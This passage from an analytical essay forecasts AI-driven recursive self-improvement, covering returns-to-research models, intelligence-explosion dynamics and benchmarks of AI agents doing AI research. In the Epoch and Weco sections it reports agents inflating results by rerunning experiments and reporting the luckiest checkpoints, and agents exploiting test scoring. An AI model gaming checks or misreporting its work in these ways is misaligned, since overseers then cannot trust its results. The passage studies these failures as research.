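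That timetable requires a fast start as well as a high r. In the simple model, reaching a tenfold pace in 18 months requires the first doubling to take about three months at r = 1.3, or under six months at r = 1.9. If efficiency triples every year, as in many estimates, it now doubles every seven and a half months. Chan and colleagues expect automation itself to provide the faster start, because one developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, while the leading companies employ thousands.

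### Experiments also need chips

The simple model leaves out the compute that experiments use. The usual way to add it is a Cobb-Douglas function, in which a weight *a* sets how much labour matters:

research effort = labour<sup>a</sup> × experiment compute<sup>1−a</sup>

Suppose labour and compute matter equally, so *a* is 0.5. If the lab's software doubles in efficiency, its AI workforce doubles but its chips don't, and research effort rises by only 41%. The next doubling then comes sooner only if r × *a* is above 1, so r must exceed 2. If the estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 describe the return to labour and compute together, each doubling would take longer than the last in a lab with fixed compute. An estimate based on researcher numbers alone also needs lowering, because researchers had more and more chips over the same years.

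It is unclear whether the number of useful experiments stays fixed. Chan and colleagues think the limited data rule out a software-only explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. They might need to, because a small experiment may reveal little about what works at a much larger scale. But researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and AI researchers could work on improving that extrapolation.

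### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

The same function lies behind Cotra's steps from a doubled pace at Anthropic to a roughly tenfold labour uplift. The growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the growth rates of training compute, g<sub>T</sub>, and algorithmic efficiency, g<sub>A</sub>. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve m times as fast to double the total:

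g<sub>T</sub> + m·g<sub>A</sub> = 2(g<sub>T</sub> + g<sub>A</sub>), so m = 2 + g<sub>T</sub>/g<sub>A</sub>

If training compute grows half as fast as algorithmic efficiency, m is 2.5, and if they grow equally fast, m is 3. Cotra widens this to a range of 2 to 3 because both the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

If experiment compute keeps growing as it did before, labour must then speed up by a factor of m<sup>1/a</sup>. When labour and compute have equal weights, that factor is m squared, which gives her range of four to nine times.

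Cotra's last step brings her estimate to roughly tenfold by allowing for diminishing returns. Hiring and chip purchases used to grow just fast enough to offset these at the old pace, but at the new pace AI has to make up a difference that widens every month. Cotra stresses that the true figure could be much higher or lower, but notes that hers roughly matches the 12-fold uplift that Anthropic staff have informally reported.

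Her allowance for harder ideas looks small. With r = 1, equal weights, algorithms that normally triple in efficiency each year, and an m of 2.5, the labour uplift needed starts at about six and rises to 14 after three months at the faster pace and 32 after six. For her allowance to be enough, either r must be well above 1, AI must have been the main cause for only a short time, or labour must count for more than half. A tenfold uplift is a reasonable order of magnitude, but the doubling of progress doesn't establish it.

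### When labour and compute substitute poorly

In a Cobb-Douglas function, enough labour can always make up for a shortage of chips. A more general function drops that assumption:

research effort = [½·labour<sup>ρ</sup> + ½·compute<sup>ρ</sup>]<sup>1/ρ</sup>

Labour and compute are measured relative to their starting levels. As ρ approaches zero, the function becomes Cobb-Douglas with equal weights. When ρ is negative, the scarcer input limits effort, and even unlimited labour can't raise effort beyond a level set by the amount of compute.

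| Assumption | Labour speed-up needed for algorithms to improve 2× as fast | For 3× as fast | Most that unlimited labour could achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cobb-Douglas, equal weights | 4× | 9× | No limit |
| Cobb-Douglas, labour weight 0.35 | 7× | 23× | No limit |
| ρ = −0.15, equal weights | 4.3× | 11× | About 100× |
| ρ = −0.5, equal weights | 5.8× | 42× | 4× |
| ρ = −1, equal weights | Out of reach | Out of reach | 2× |

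The AI Futures Model uses −0.15 as its median value of ρ, which is nearly Cobb-Douglas over the first few doublings. At −0.5, a lab could accelerate at first and then stall at four times its old pace, with thousands of AI researchers short of chips, so an early acceleration is weak evidence of a long one. If METR is right that Anthropic's overall pace has doubled, and if AI labour caused most of that, a ρ as low as −1 becomes hard to defend, though −0.5 would still fit.

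### A forecast without full automation

In February 2026, the research note METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* set out a model in which AI never automates all of AI research. Software efficiency S changes according to

dS/dt = (L/(1−f))<sup>α</sup> · C<sup>ζ</sup> · S<sup>1−β</sup>

Here L is the human workforce, C is compute and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the tasks AI can't do, so when f is 90%, each remaining task gets ten times as many people. The exponents α and ζ set the returns to labour and compute, and β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. As effective compute rises, f follows an S-curve that approaches 100% but never reaches it.

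The median run passes 99% automation in 2032. In most runs, research output by 2035 is 300 to 3,000 times its starting level. Growth never becomes hyperbolic, because the model assumes that some human work always remains. METR deliberately chose several conservative assumptions, including this one. The model therefore supports expecting very fast progress without an explosion, but it doesn't rule out faster growth.

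The date depends most on β and on how quickly better AI turns into more automation. Across METR's range for the latter, software has to become between 4.5 and 67 times as efficient to raise automation from 50% to 73% with the same compute. Labour's weight in research matters much less here than for the lab with fixed chips, because METR assumes compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029. Someone can therefore doubt a software-only explosion and still expect nearly complete automation in the early 2030s.

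Most of METR's input ranges are educated guesses, and there is little history to test them against because AI automated so little research before 2025. The starting value of f, the share of research that AI automates, may already look low. METR put it between 25% and 50% in January 2026, which implies an uplift of 1.3 to 2 times. A tenfold uplift would require an f of 90%, and even on METR's fastest setting, going from 50% to 90% takes a 27-fold increase in effective compute. Effective compute initially grows about 13-fold a year in the model, so that increase would take more than a year at the initial rate. If Cotra's estimate for the autumn is roughly right, Anthropic was ahead of METR's whole range.

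### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether today's loop could speed up by itself, with people still working in it and no growth in staff or compute. They multiply three quantities:

- returns to research, r, which they put at about 1;
- the percentage rise in research productivity that comes with one more ECI point;
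- the number of ECI points that better algorithms add, which is about 6.5 each time efficiency rises 2.7-fold (by a factor of e, the base of natural logarithms).

The loop sustains itself if the product is above 1, so each ECI point has to raise research productivity by at least 15% (1 × 0.15 × 6.5 ≈ 1). Their rough estimate, based on the uplift that engineers report, is that each point has raised it by 9% since coding agents came into use. A doubling of algorithmic efficiency is worth about 4.5 ECI points, so at 9% per point it makes a lab about one and a half times as productive. The lab would have to become twice as productive to keep up the pace.

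On these figures, the loop has about 60% of the strength it needs to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that self-sustaining acceleration isn't happening yet but could soon, since the gain per point has been rising. Chan and colleagues rely on this result when they describe AI's productivity gains as below the threshold for such acceleration but probably approaching it.

The conclusion is sensitive to r, which nobody knows well. Cunningham and colleagues use a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, which comes from research on initial training. They also cite estimates of 3.5-fold and tenfold for all stages of training combined. If the tenfold figure is right and research effort triples each year, r is 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%, below the measured 9%. An error in the other direction is also possible. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research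 compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort is now growing sixfold a year and efficiency still triples, r is only 0.6 and the threshold rises to 25%.

Even above the threshold, AI might accelerate only part of the work. Suppose training cost has two equal parts and AI can reduce only one of them. Eliminating that part would halve the total cost, and further progress would then depend on the other part. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt". They expect larger gains in work that is easy to check, such as making existing models run faster, than in designing new architectures. AI could also get much better at improving algorithms but only slightly better at other work that needs scarce data, so rapid progress inside the lab might not lead to explosive economic growth.

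Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, argues that progress in research would carry over. AI research has measures of success that are easy to compute, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, and improvements found on one task have often helped with many others. The Transformer, for example, began as a way to translate text. In an experiment he funded, better data explained more of the progress in initial training since 2019 than better architectures did. Most of the gains in data came from filtering and synthetic text, which machine-learning researchers can produce without experts in other fields. He also discusses an objection that is harder to answer, which is that much of the work lies in turning a vague goal into a measure that a model can't game. His examples show that good measures exist for some goals, but they don't show that AI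 can invent new ones.

### Losses and delays around the loop

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, accepts that AI is improving AI research but denies that this leads to a fast takeoff. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) expected coding assistants to bring a year or more of rapid progress by making difficult engineering approachable. But he found it hard to imagine another big step for language models, and wasn't sure which new kinds of work they would master that year.

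Losses stop self-improvement from running away only if they make each gain smaller than the one before. If each gain produces another 70% as large, the total (1 + 0.7 + 0.49 and so on) approaches about 3.3 times the first gain, which is a real benefit without an explosion. But if each gain would produce one twice as large without losses, and the lab wastes 30% of the benefit, each gain is still 1.4 times the last. To support Lambert's conclusion, we would need to measure how large each gain is compared with the last, after losses.

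Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, gives a formula for what is left:

R<sub>AI</sub> = χ·a ÷ σ

In this formula, *a* is how much a small gain in AI's research ability could raise research productivity, χ is the fraction of that increase that survives testing, review and deployment, and σ is how much harder the same gain makes further progress. Suppose a gain could make research 10% more productive, 60% of that survives, and the next gain is 8% harder to get. R<sub>AI</sub> is then 0.75, so the effect dies away. If better review let 90% survive, R<sub>AI</sub> would be 1.125 and the effect would grow. R<sub>AI</sub> can therefore rise above 1 without any change in the model, and there is no particular level of intelligence at which this happens.

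Adding money or staff speeds up progress in Burtsev's basic model but doesn't change R<sub>AI</sub>, so fast progress doesn't prove that a loop is self-sustaining. A runaway can also be temporary. In one of his examples, σ doubles by the time a research approach is halfway to its limit and reaches five times its starting value at 80% of the way. A loop that starts with an R<sub>AI</sub> of 2.5 would fall to 1.25 at halfway and 0.5 at 80%. A new architecture could move the limit and restart the process. Several labs can also cross the threshold together when none would alone. If each gain at one of two labs leads to 0.7 of a further gain there and 0.4 at the other, the combined figure is 1.1.

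The length of the development cycle limits how fast an advantage can grow. With an R<sub>AI</sub> of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, it can grow at most 1.5-fold every six months, or 2.25-fold a year, however many researchers the lab has. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, published by Forethought in 2026, proves that hyperbolic growth requires the cycle time to shrink rapidly towards zero. It also identifies growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity.

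In the earlier example with r = 1.3, the tenth doubling would take less than three months. Chan and colleagues note that large training runs can take three months or more, so a lab that needed a new run for every doubling would be limited by training time once its software had become about 500 times as efficient. The lab might avoid this limit by repeatedly training the same model further, though nobody knows how much improvement that can produce. Such a delay would prevent progress from becoming infinitely fast, but progress could still accelerate greatly before reaching the limit.

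### If compute can grow too

These tests mostly hold compute fixed, but better AI can also increase compute, because a company with a better model earns more and buys more chips. The paper *three types of intelligence explosion* adds two other loops. In one, AI designs better chips, and in the other, it helps to manufacture more of them. Either could drive acceleration even if the acceleration from software alone fades out. Both would start more gradually, because factories take years to build, so they matter less for a forecast about 2027 or 2028 than for one about the 2030s.

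Cunningham and colleagues show that the strengths of the feedback loops add together. If the software loop has a strength of 0.6 and the loops through revenue, data and compute contribute another 0.5, the total exceeds 1, though neither part does alone. A forecaster who says the loop is too weak therefore has to specify whether that means the software loop alone or all of the company's loops combined.

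### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

Naam makes the most quantitative case against an explosion, estimating that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to produce one. He charts the loop's strength using Cunningham and colleagues' model, but their own figures imply that it would have to be only 1.7 times stronger. If he keeps the rest of their calibration, his range means that each ECI point raises research productivity by about 1.5% to 3%, compared with their 9%. He draws on records of how AI performs inside OpenAI, whereas they use engineers' own reports of uplift.

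Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, summarises Naam's case as four premises: AI can automate only short pieces of research; better models yield smaller and smaller gains in research speed; keeping up the pace takes exponentially more money and compute; and, as of September, progress showed no sign of accelerating.

In November, Naam (2026) answered the faster forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* converts ECI scores into time horizons at 80% success and compares them with the horizons the companies measured on their own work. For the same models, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models on 1 September, the conversion gave 26.7 hours, while OpenAI's central estimate was about 12 minutes. The internal horizon also grew much more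 slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. Naam argues that forecasters had to rely on tidy benchmarks when nothing better existed, but should now change their minds.

This is strong evidence against reading a benchmark horizon as the length of real project that AI can finish alone. It is weaker evidence against a strong self-improvement loop, because AI can save researchers a lot of time while needing frequent correction. An agent that fails at half its jobs still saves time if a person can spot the failures in minutes. Staff may also give better models harder jobs, which would hide some of the improvement. Naam himself lists two further objections: some of the tasks may be impossible, and Anthropic may be well ahead of the other labs.

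METR's November findings undercut Naam's premise that progress isn't accelerating. METR found that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Naam replies that Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling evidence. That is a fair reason to be less confident in the finding, but the premise can no longer be treated as settled.

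His premises about diminishing returns and rising cost still hold. Smith reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found both faster progress and a higher price for each unit of it, and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. The premise about short tasks also still holds at OpenAI and Google, the two companies with published data.

The factor of five to ten now looks too pessimistic. Anthropic reported an uplift of roughly four times for Claude Mythos Preview in the spring, and staff informally reported about 12 times by November. If capability rose by ten ECI points in between, labour productivity grew by about 11% per point. If labour also makes up half of research effort, effort grew by about 5.5% per point, which is roughly twice the top of Naam's implied range but well short of 15%. This supports a weaker version of his claim, that software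 alone probably couldn't sustain acceleration yet but falls short by a factor nearer to three than to ten. However, the self-reports could be inflated, and the ten-point rise is an assumption.

Lambert's emphasis had also shifted by September. In *Where I stand on RSI* (2026), he describes thousands of agents working fairly productively at the leading labs, and argues that the anxious, competitive culture around those labs amplifies every concern about AI. He recalls that the main risks people debated in 2023 and 2024 didn't appear when expected. This is a reason to discount the confidence of people inside the labs, but it is not evidence about r.

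### What to measure, and how

Most of the disagreement comes down to a few numbers. The estimates below come mainly from Cunningham and colleagues, METR and Chan and colleagues.

| Quantity | Current estimate | How well measured | What would measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | 3-fold for initial training; 3.5- to 10-fold for all stages | Poorly since 2024 | Labs publish the training compute of new models |
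| Yearly growth in research effort | Staff 2- to 3-fold; chips about 3.3-fold | No public spending figures for AI labour | Labs publish spending on staff, experiments and running AI researchers |
| Research productivity gained per ECI point | About 9% | Very poorly | Trial that randomly gives teams older or newer models |
| ECI points per doubling of efficiency | About 4.5 | Best of these | Measure algorithmic gains at several sizes of model |
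| Substitution between labour and compute (ρ) | Near zero in two forecasting models | Inconclusive | Trial that varies researchers and chips separately |
| Speed of automation | 4.5- to 67-fold software gain to go from 50% to 73% | A guess | Repeat the same uplift trial with each new model |
| Time round the loop | Large training runs can take 3 months or more | Labs can measure it | Track improvements from first test to use in the next model |

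The most useful single experiment would test how much research a better model adds. A lab could take similar teams with equal chips and staff, and randomly assign half to use the newest model and half to use one from a year earlier. After three months, it would compare how much each group had cut the compute needed to reach a fixed score. If the models differ by ten ECI points and the loop is at Cunningham and colleagues' threshold, the group with the newer model should make about 4.7 times as much research progress. At 9% per point, it should make about 2.5 times as much, and at Naam's implied rates, only 1.2 to 1.4 times. Even a fairly small trial could distinguish Naam's rates from the threshold.

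Measuring ρ takes a bigger intervention. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that, instead of running a trial, labs could ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. But with equal weights, doubling labour alone should raise output by 41% if ρ is zero, 37% if it is −0.5 and 33% if it is −1, and no manager could judge such small differences. The differences are larger with ten times the labour, which should multiply output by 3.2, 2.3 and 1.8 respectively. No lab could hire that many people for a trial, but it could give one group ten times as many AI researchers and hold the group's experiment compute fixed.

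## Testing whether AI can do AI research

AI research involves several kinds of work, and AI does some of them much better than others, although the models in the previous section treat them all as one kind of labour. Suppose a researcher thinks a model could learn just as much from half the training data. She has already chosen a question, and next she has to do the engineering, which means writing the code and getting it to run on the chips. She also has to design and run experiments, and judge whether a better score is a real gain or luck. If the idea doesn't work, she has to change course, which may mean dropping the question.

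Weakness in one of these parts can hold back the whole project. Suppose an agent does four of the five parts well 95% of the time, but changes course well only 20% of the time. If a project needs all five, the agent will complete 0.95<sup>4</sup> × 0.2, or about 16%, of its projects. Making it perfect at the other four would raise that only to 20%. If a person who always knew when to change course made that decision instead, the rate would rise to 81%. AI can therefore speed up research a great deal under human direction long before it can do research without people.

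### Engineering tests

The early tests mostly covered engineering. MLE-bench consists of 75 contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive models. When OpenAI released it in October 2024, the best agent did well enough to earn a medal in about 17% of them. RE-Bench, which METR released the next month, has seven research-engineering problems. The best agents scored four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but only half as high when both had 32. In PaperBench, released in April 2025, an agent has to replicate a published AI paper by writing all the code itself. The best agent at launch scored 21%.

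Agents have since overtaken people on several tasks of this kind. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an automated search that beat the human baseline on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible. The paper also reports that agents reproduce published research far better than they did two years ago.

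A model can set a faster time without a new idea. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a similar contest to train an image classifier. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 gained most of their speed by shortening training from 10.5 passes through the data to between 9 and 9.75. Claude Fable improved on a stronger existing program, which the other two models could not do.

In all of these tests, people chose the problem and supplied a way to score each attempt. Researchers often have to start without either.

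### Two papers in six days

Kirgis and colleagues wanted to test AI agents on research that has no ready-made score. They gave an agent the main question from each of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public, so the agent couldn't look up the answers. One of each paper's authors, who had spent months on the same question, then reviewed what the agent wrote. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

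One question was whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing the numbers inside its network. The other was how to build an alarm for a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The alarm had to detect, without access to the right answers, when the model was losing accuracy on new data.

Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days (including a one-day extension), $3,000 in credits for running the model, separate credits for renting chips, and full web access. Each could also send its drafts to an AI referee agent and three outside AI reviewing tools.

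Kirgis and colleagues report that both papers clearly failed. On the conference's six-point scale, the paper on personality traits scored 2, a reject, and the paper on the alarm scored 1, a strong reject.

The agents handled the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, debugged rented machines that kept crashing, and produced complete papers, although nine of 11 collaborators had predicted that they would get stuck in a loop of errors. The reviewers also thought the agents' initial ideas were reasonable and similar to their own early ones, and found a few minor results interesting.

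The agents stopped exploring early when those ideas ran into difficulty. The agent working on personality traits planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The agent working on the alarm tried six approaches and gave up on all of them within 14 hours, after small tests on artificial data. It then wrote a paper arguing that no alarm of the intended kind could work. Its reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". The other reviewer, David Africa, said his agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

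Across 15 rounds of revision, the agents' own AI referee never recommended acceptance, and it pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers raised later. The agents responded by adding caveats and claiming less. Neither started again, though both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. They also forgot instructions over the six days, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit.

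Both papers were bad, so a referee that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. The results therefore don't show that AI can already judge research better than it can produce it.

### How much weight two rejections can bear

Two papers are a very small sample. An agent that could get half its papers accepted would still have both rejected a quarter of the time. Bad luck is a less likely explanation here, though, because neither paper scored close to acceptance.

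The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and each had already answered the question in a different way. The core team discloses that some members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. The rules also required a paper and gave the agents no way to report finding nothing, which may have pushed the agent working on the alarm towards its sweeping negative claim.

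Opus 4.8 is no longer a leading model, but a newer one might not have done much better. When the team repeated the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, most of the failures recurred. This agent had the opposite problem with money, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days and leaving little to test its best idea at scale. It did find and use data from a real case of changing conditions, whereas the first agent had relied almost entirely on artificial examples. The team could not test Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research.

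Epoch AI obtained a similar result with an objective score, so bias in the grading can't explain it. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of chip time each to invent a better method for the later stage of training. They compared the results with a method in which a model learns from its own mistakes, taken from a recent paper that neither model had seen. Sol achieved at most 35% of that method's gain, and 15% after an adjustment for slower training, while Fable 5 achieved none of it.

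Both models then inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and reporting the luckiest ones. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model being trained). Kirgis and colleagues found no such behaviour in their two main runs. A lab that delegates research to AI therefore can't assume the write-up is honest, and checking it uses up some of the time saved.

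Owen and Bye set a high bar, though, by comparing the agents with a human method that had worked well enough to publish. Most human researchers given the same chip time would probably have fallen short of it too, but the study had no human control group to measure by how much.

### Better experiments from the same chips

Agents do much better when they have a well-defined problem and a reliable score. Research taste is the skill of choosing which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested one part of this skill. It supplied the questions, so it tested only the design of experiments and the conclusions drawn from them.

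The model under test described each experiment in words, and a separate agent, always running on Opus 4.8, wrote the code, ran it and reported the score. This split was meant to keep coding skill from affecting the result. The tested model then proposed the next experiment, and the process repeated until it had used 40 hours on a single H100, a powerful Nvidia AI chip, or 120 hours had passed. The eight tasks included choosing training data, training small language models and making models resist hostile prompts.

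The researchers also recruited 24 human experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task, with the same coding agent and limits as the models. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The best human attempt on each task became the standard.

The main measure is a multiplier, the chip time an expert needs to reach a given score divided by the chip time the model needs. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), which is roughly like matching an expert's final 40-hour result in 17 hours. The comparison favors the humans because it sets a model's average performance against the best of two or more people. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

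A multiplier of 2.3 has the same effect as 2.3 times as many hours on the chip, so it is easy to use in the previous section's models. If labour and compute matter equally, 2.3 times the effective experiment compute raises research effort by about 50%. This assumes the advantage carries over from one chip to the thousands a frontier lab uses.

### Fast progress on one measure only

The leading models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. But the quality of their final results has doubled about every 14.6 months throughout, with no significant speed-up.

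The two measures can differ widely because progress on a task tends to level off. Suppose an expert reaches 95% of the final score after 20 hours and spends another 20 on the last 5%. A slightly better model that reaches 100% in the first 20 hours has a multiplier of 2, although its score at that point is only about 5% higher than the expert's. A forecaster who cares about scarce chips should use the multiplier, but not as a measure of how much better the discoveries are.

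The choice greatly affects a forecasting model's results. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Model, the model's median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. The chance that improvements in research taste alone would produce runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%. They describe these results as naive extrapolations. AI's ability to choose good questions may improve more slowly than its ability to design experiments, in which case the trend would overstate how fast research taste as a whole is improving.

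The models also reached their scores without inventing much. Another AI classified 540 of their final submissions and about 1,600 other experiments from the most efficient runs, and found no component that was new to the literature. The human submissions had none either, so the tasks may simply have rewarded skilful use of known methods.

Fable 5.1 was still weak at judging results. The strongest experts began by measuring how much scores varied by chance, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. It also tended to put several training runs into one experiment, so it seldom abandoned an idea halfway through.

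### Work that an employer would accept

Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the models by the standard Epoch applies to its employees. The test covered 11 tasks and six models, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). The leaders in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the marks on average.

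In November, Hong reported results for newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, but none of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task. Two Claude models came closest, reaching the level Epoch would expect from a contractor in the analysis of a data centre.

Models showed weaknesses in the research tasks similar to those in the shadow evaluations. They reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a serious problem for an agent that must decide whether its work is finished.

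Epoch's tasks reflect the needs of one small research group, and several of them, such as graphic design, have little to do with building AI models. The tasks are useful mainly because, like work in an ordinary job, they come with vague instructions and scattered background information.

Very few tests measure how well AI chooses research questions. Anthropic built one called TASTE (unrelated to TasteVal), in which the model sees 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and has to pick the one in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. Fable 5 agreed with them 60% of the time. Anthropic estimates that another human researcher would agree 77% of the time, and random guessing would give 50%. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so Fable 5 may have been little better than chance. An AI wrote the proposals, and picking the better of two is easier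 than thinking of a good one.

### Why the results don't conflict

Most of the gap between the shadow evaluations and TasteVal must come from the kind of work, rather than from Opus 5.5 being a newer model than Opus 4.8. Jaffe and Sherburn also tested Opus 4.8, the model that wrote the two rejected papers, and found a multiplier of 0.84, with an interval of 0.45 to 1.78. That made it roughly as efficient as the best human experts.

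TasteVal gives a model a problem that is known to be tractable and a score after every experiment, so the model can see when an idea has failed and try another. An agent in a shadow evaluation had to decide for itself what would count as progress, whether a failed test meant the idea was wrong or the test was poor, and when to start again.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested part of this explanation by hiding the scoring method on four of their tasks. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With so few tasks, the drops could be due to chance. The drops probably also exaggerate the effect, because the human standard came from experts who could see their scores.

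Epoch's result also differs because TasteVal compares a model with a person, while Epoch checked whether the work was good enough to use. An analysis that does most things well can still have one fault that makes it unusable, so a model can average 82% without any of its analyses passing.

| Test | Parts of research it reaches | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, MLE-bench, PaperBench | Engineering, with a score or marking scheme supplied | Agents now beat people on some similar tasks |
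| TasteVal | Designing experiments and judging results, with a score supplied | Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert |
| TASTE | Choosing between proposed questions | Fable 5 agreed with researchers 60% of the time |
| InnovationEval (Owen and Bye) | Everything except choosing the question, with a score supplied | At most 15% of the human method's gain, after adjustment |
| Shadow evaluations | Everything except choosing the question | One reject and one strong reject |
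| Epoch's own work | Planning, analysis and writing | Up to 82% of the marks, but no task at the employee standard |

These results fit a forecast in which AI rapidly takes over well-defined research while people choose the problems and decide when to abandon an approach. They are evidence against any claim that the models of mid-2026 could run a research programme alone. They are much weaker evidence about what models will be able to do in 2028, because nobody has yet repeated the open-ended tests often enough to measure a trend.

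### An agent that rewrites its own code

None of these tests shows whether an AI that improves itself gets better at improving itself. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), from the company Weco AI, reports the closest experiment so far. The underlying language models stayed the same while the harness improved. The harness is the code that controls how an agent searches for solutions, manages its memory and checks its work.

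The system's research agent, running on Gemini 3 Flash, worked on tasks in machine learning, algorithm design and harness design. A second agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, read the results and proposed a change to the research agent's code. The system then tested the changed agent on a fixed budget, graded its solutions on data it hadn't seen, and kept the change only if the grade beat the previous best. People built the tasks and the grading, but the eight-day run was autonomous.

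The run produced 99 proposals, seven of which became the new best version in turn, raising the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own agent, which people had spent two years developing, scored 0.749. The run started from a stripped-down version of an earlier Weco agent, so about 60% of the gain only matched what people had already achieved.

Gains continued for most of the run but didn't come faster. The first two successful changes were the second and sixth proposals. The other five came 8 to 22 proposals apart, and the last 14 proposals brought no improvement. Two further runs produced two and four successful changes. This looks like steady engineering progress, but the runs are too short to show whether it would soon have levelled off.

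Keeping the highest of many noisy grades tends to reward luck, so tests on fresh tasks matter more than the grade. Srikanth and colleagues used four outside benchmarks, including one in weather forecasting, which was unlike anything in the run. The final agent matched or beat the human-built one on all four, but it beat the version from step 47 on only two, so it is unclear how much the second half of the run added. On another set of tasks, the share of results that gained their score by exploiting the test fell from 55% to 32% as the run went on.

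The loop was not fully closed, because Weco's human-built agent proposed the changes throughout, and each success changed only the code it was editing. To test whether an improved agent would be better at making further improvements, the researchers put one in charge of proposing changes. It found more improvements, but the results were too noisy to show that it was better at this than the human-built agent, and repeating the run enough times would have cost too much. The experiment shows that AI can improve a research agent and that the improvements transfer to new tasks, but it doesn't show whether each gain makes the next one easier, which an intelligence explosion would require.

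### Designing a better test

A stronger test would combine the open questions of the shadow evaluations with the human comparison in TasteVal. Research groups could contribute 20 questions from projects they have finished but not published. Some of the projects should be failures, since including only successes would make human research look more reliable than it is. An AI agent and a human researcher new to the project would each attempt every question.

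Twenty questions would be enough to detect a large difference. If people produced ten acceptable papers and AI produced two, a gap that wide would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. If all 20 AI papers failed, a true success rate above 14% would be unlikely.

AI agents and human researchers need the same access to chips and data, but organisers can fairly match the rest of their budgets by either time or money. Equal time would test whether AI can replace a researcher directly. With equal money, an agent could make about 32 attempts for each human one at TasteVal's prices. The agent would then have to choose which attempt to submit, because picking out the best result is part of a researcher's job. Organisers should also publish every submission, so that a developer can't enter dozens of papers in a conference and announce only the one that got in.

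Graders shouldn't know who wrote each paper. Blinding them can be hard because AI papers can be easy to recognise. For example, one of the agents in the shadow evaluations put no figures in the main body of its paper, whereas the human authors included 15. An editor could put all the papers into a common format, and graders could guess who wrote each one to test whether the blinding worked. Each paper also needs several graders, because reviewers can disagree. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which separate NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

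A single overall grade would not show why an agent failed. The organisers could also give agents projects in which the first approach has already failed, without telling them, and record how long they take to abandon it. Agents should be free to report that they found no answer. Asking them to predict their own grades would show whether they can judge when their work is good enough.

Questions go out of date quickly. Owen and Bye found that models released after they built their test had probably been trained on the human paper. Each generation of models therefore needs new questions, and at least one older model should be tested on them too. If an older model passes 10% of both the old and new sets while its successor passes 40% of the new set, the improvement comes from the model and not from easier questions.

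Twenty human attempts would cost about $180,000 at TasteVal's prices, though week-long projects would probably cost more. Expert time is harder to find, since three reviews for each of 40 papers makes 120 reviews, and a careful review can take days.

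## Measuring how much AI speeds up a lab

Agents that can't run a research project alone may still make the people around them much faster. Labs measure this effect in several ways, listed here from weakest to strongest: the share of code that AI writes, output per engineer, staff's own estimates, controlled trials, and the pace at which the lab's models improve. The figures that are easiest to publish are the least informative. Only the pace of model improvement measures the result forecasters care about, but it doesn't show what caused a change in that pace.

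### More code than progress

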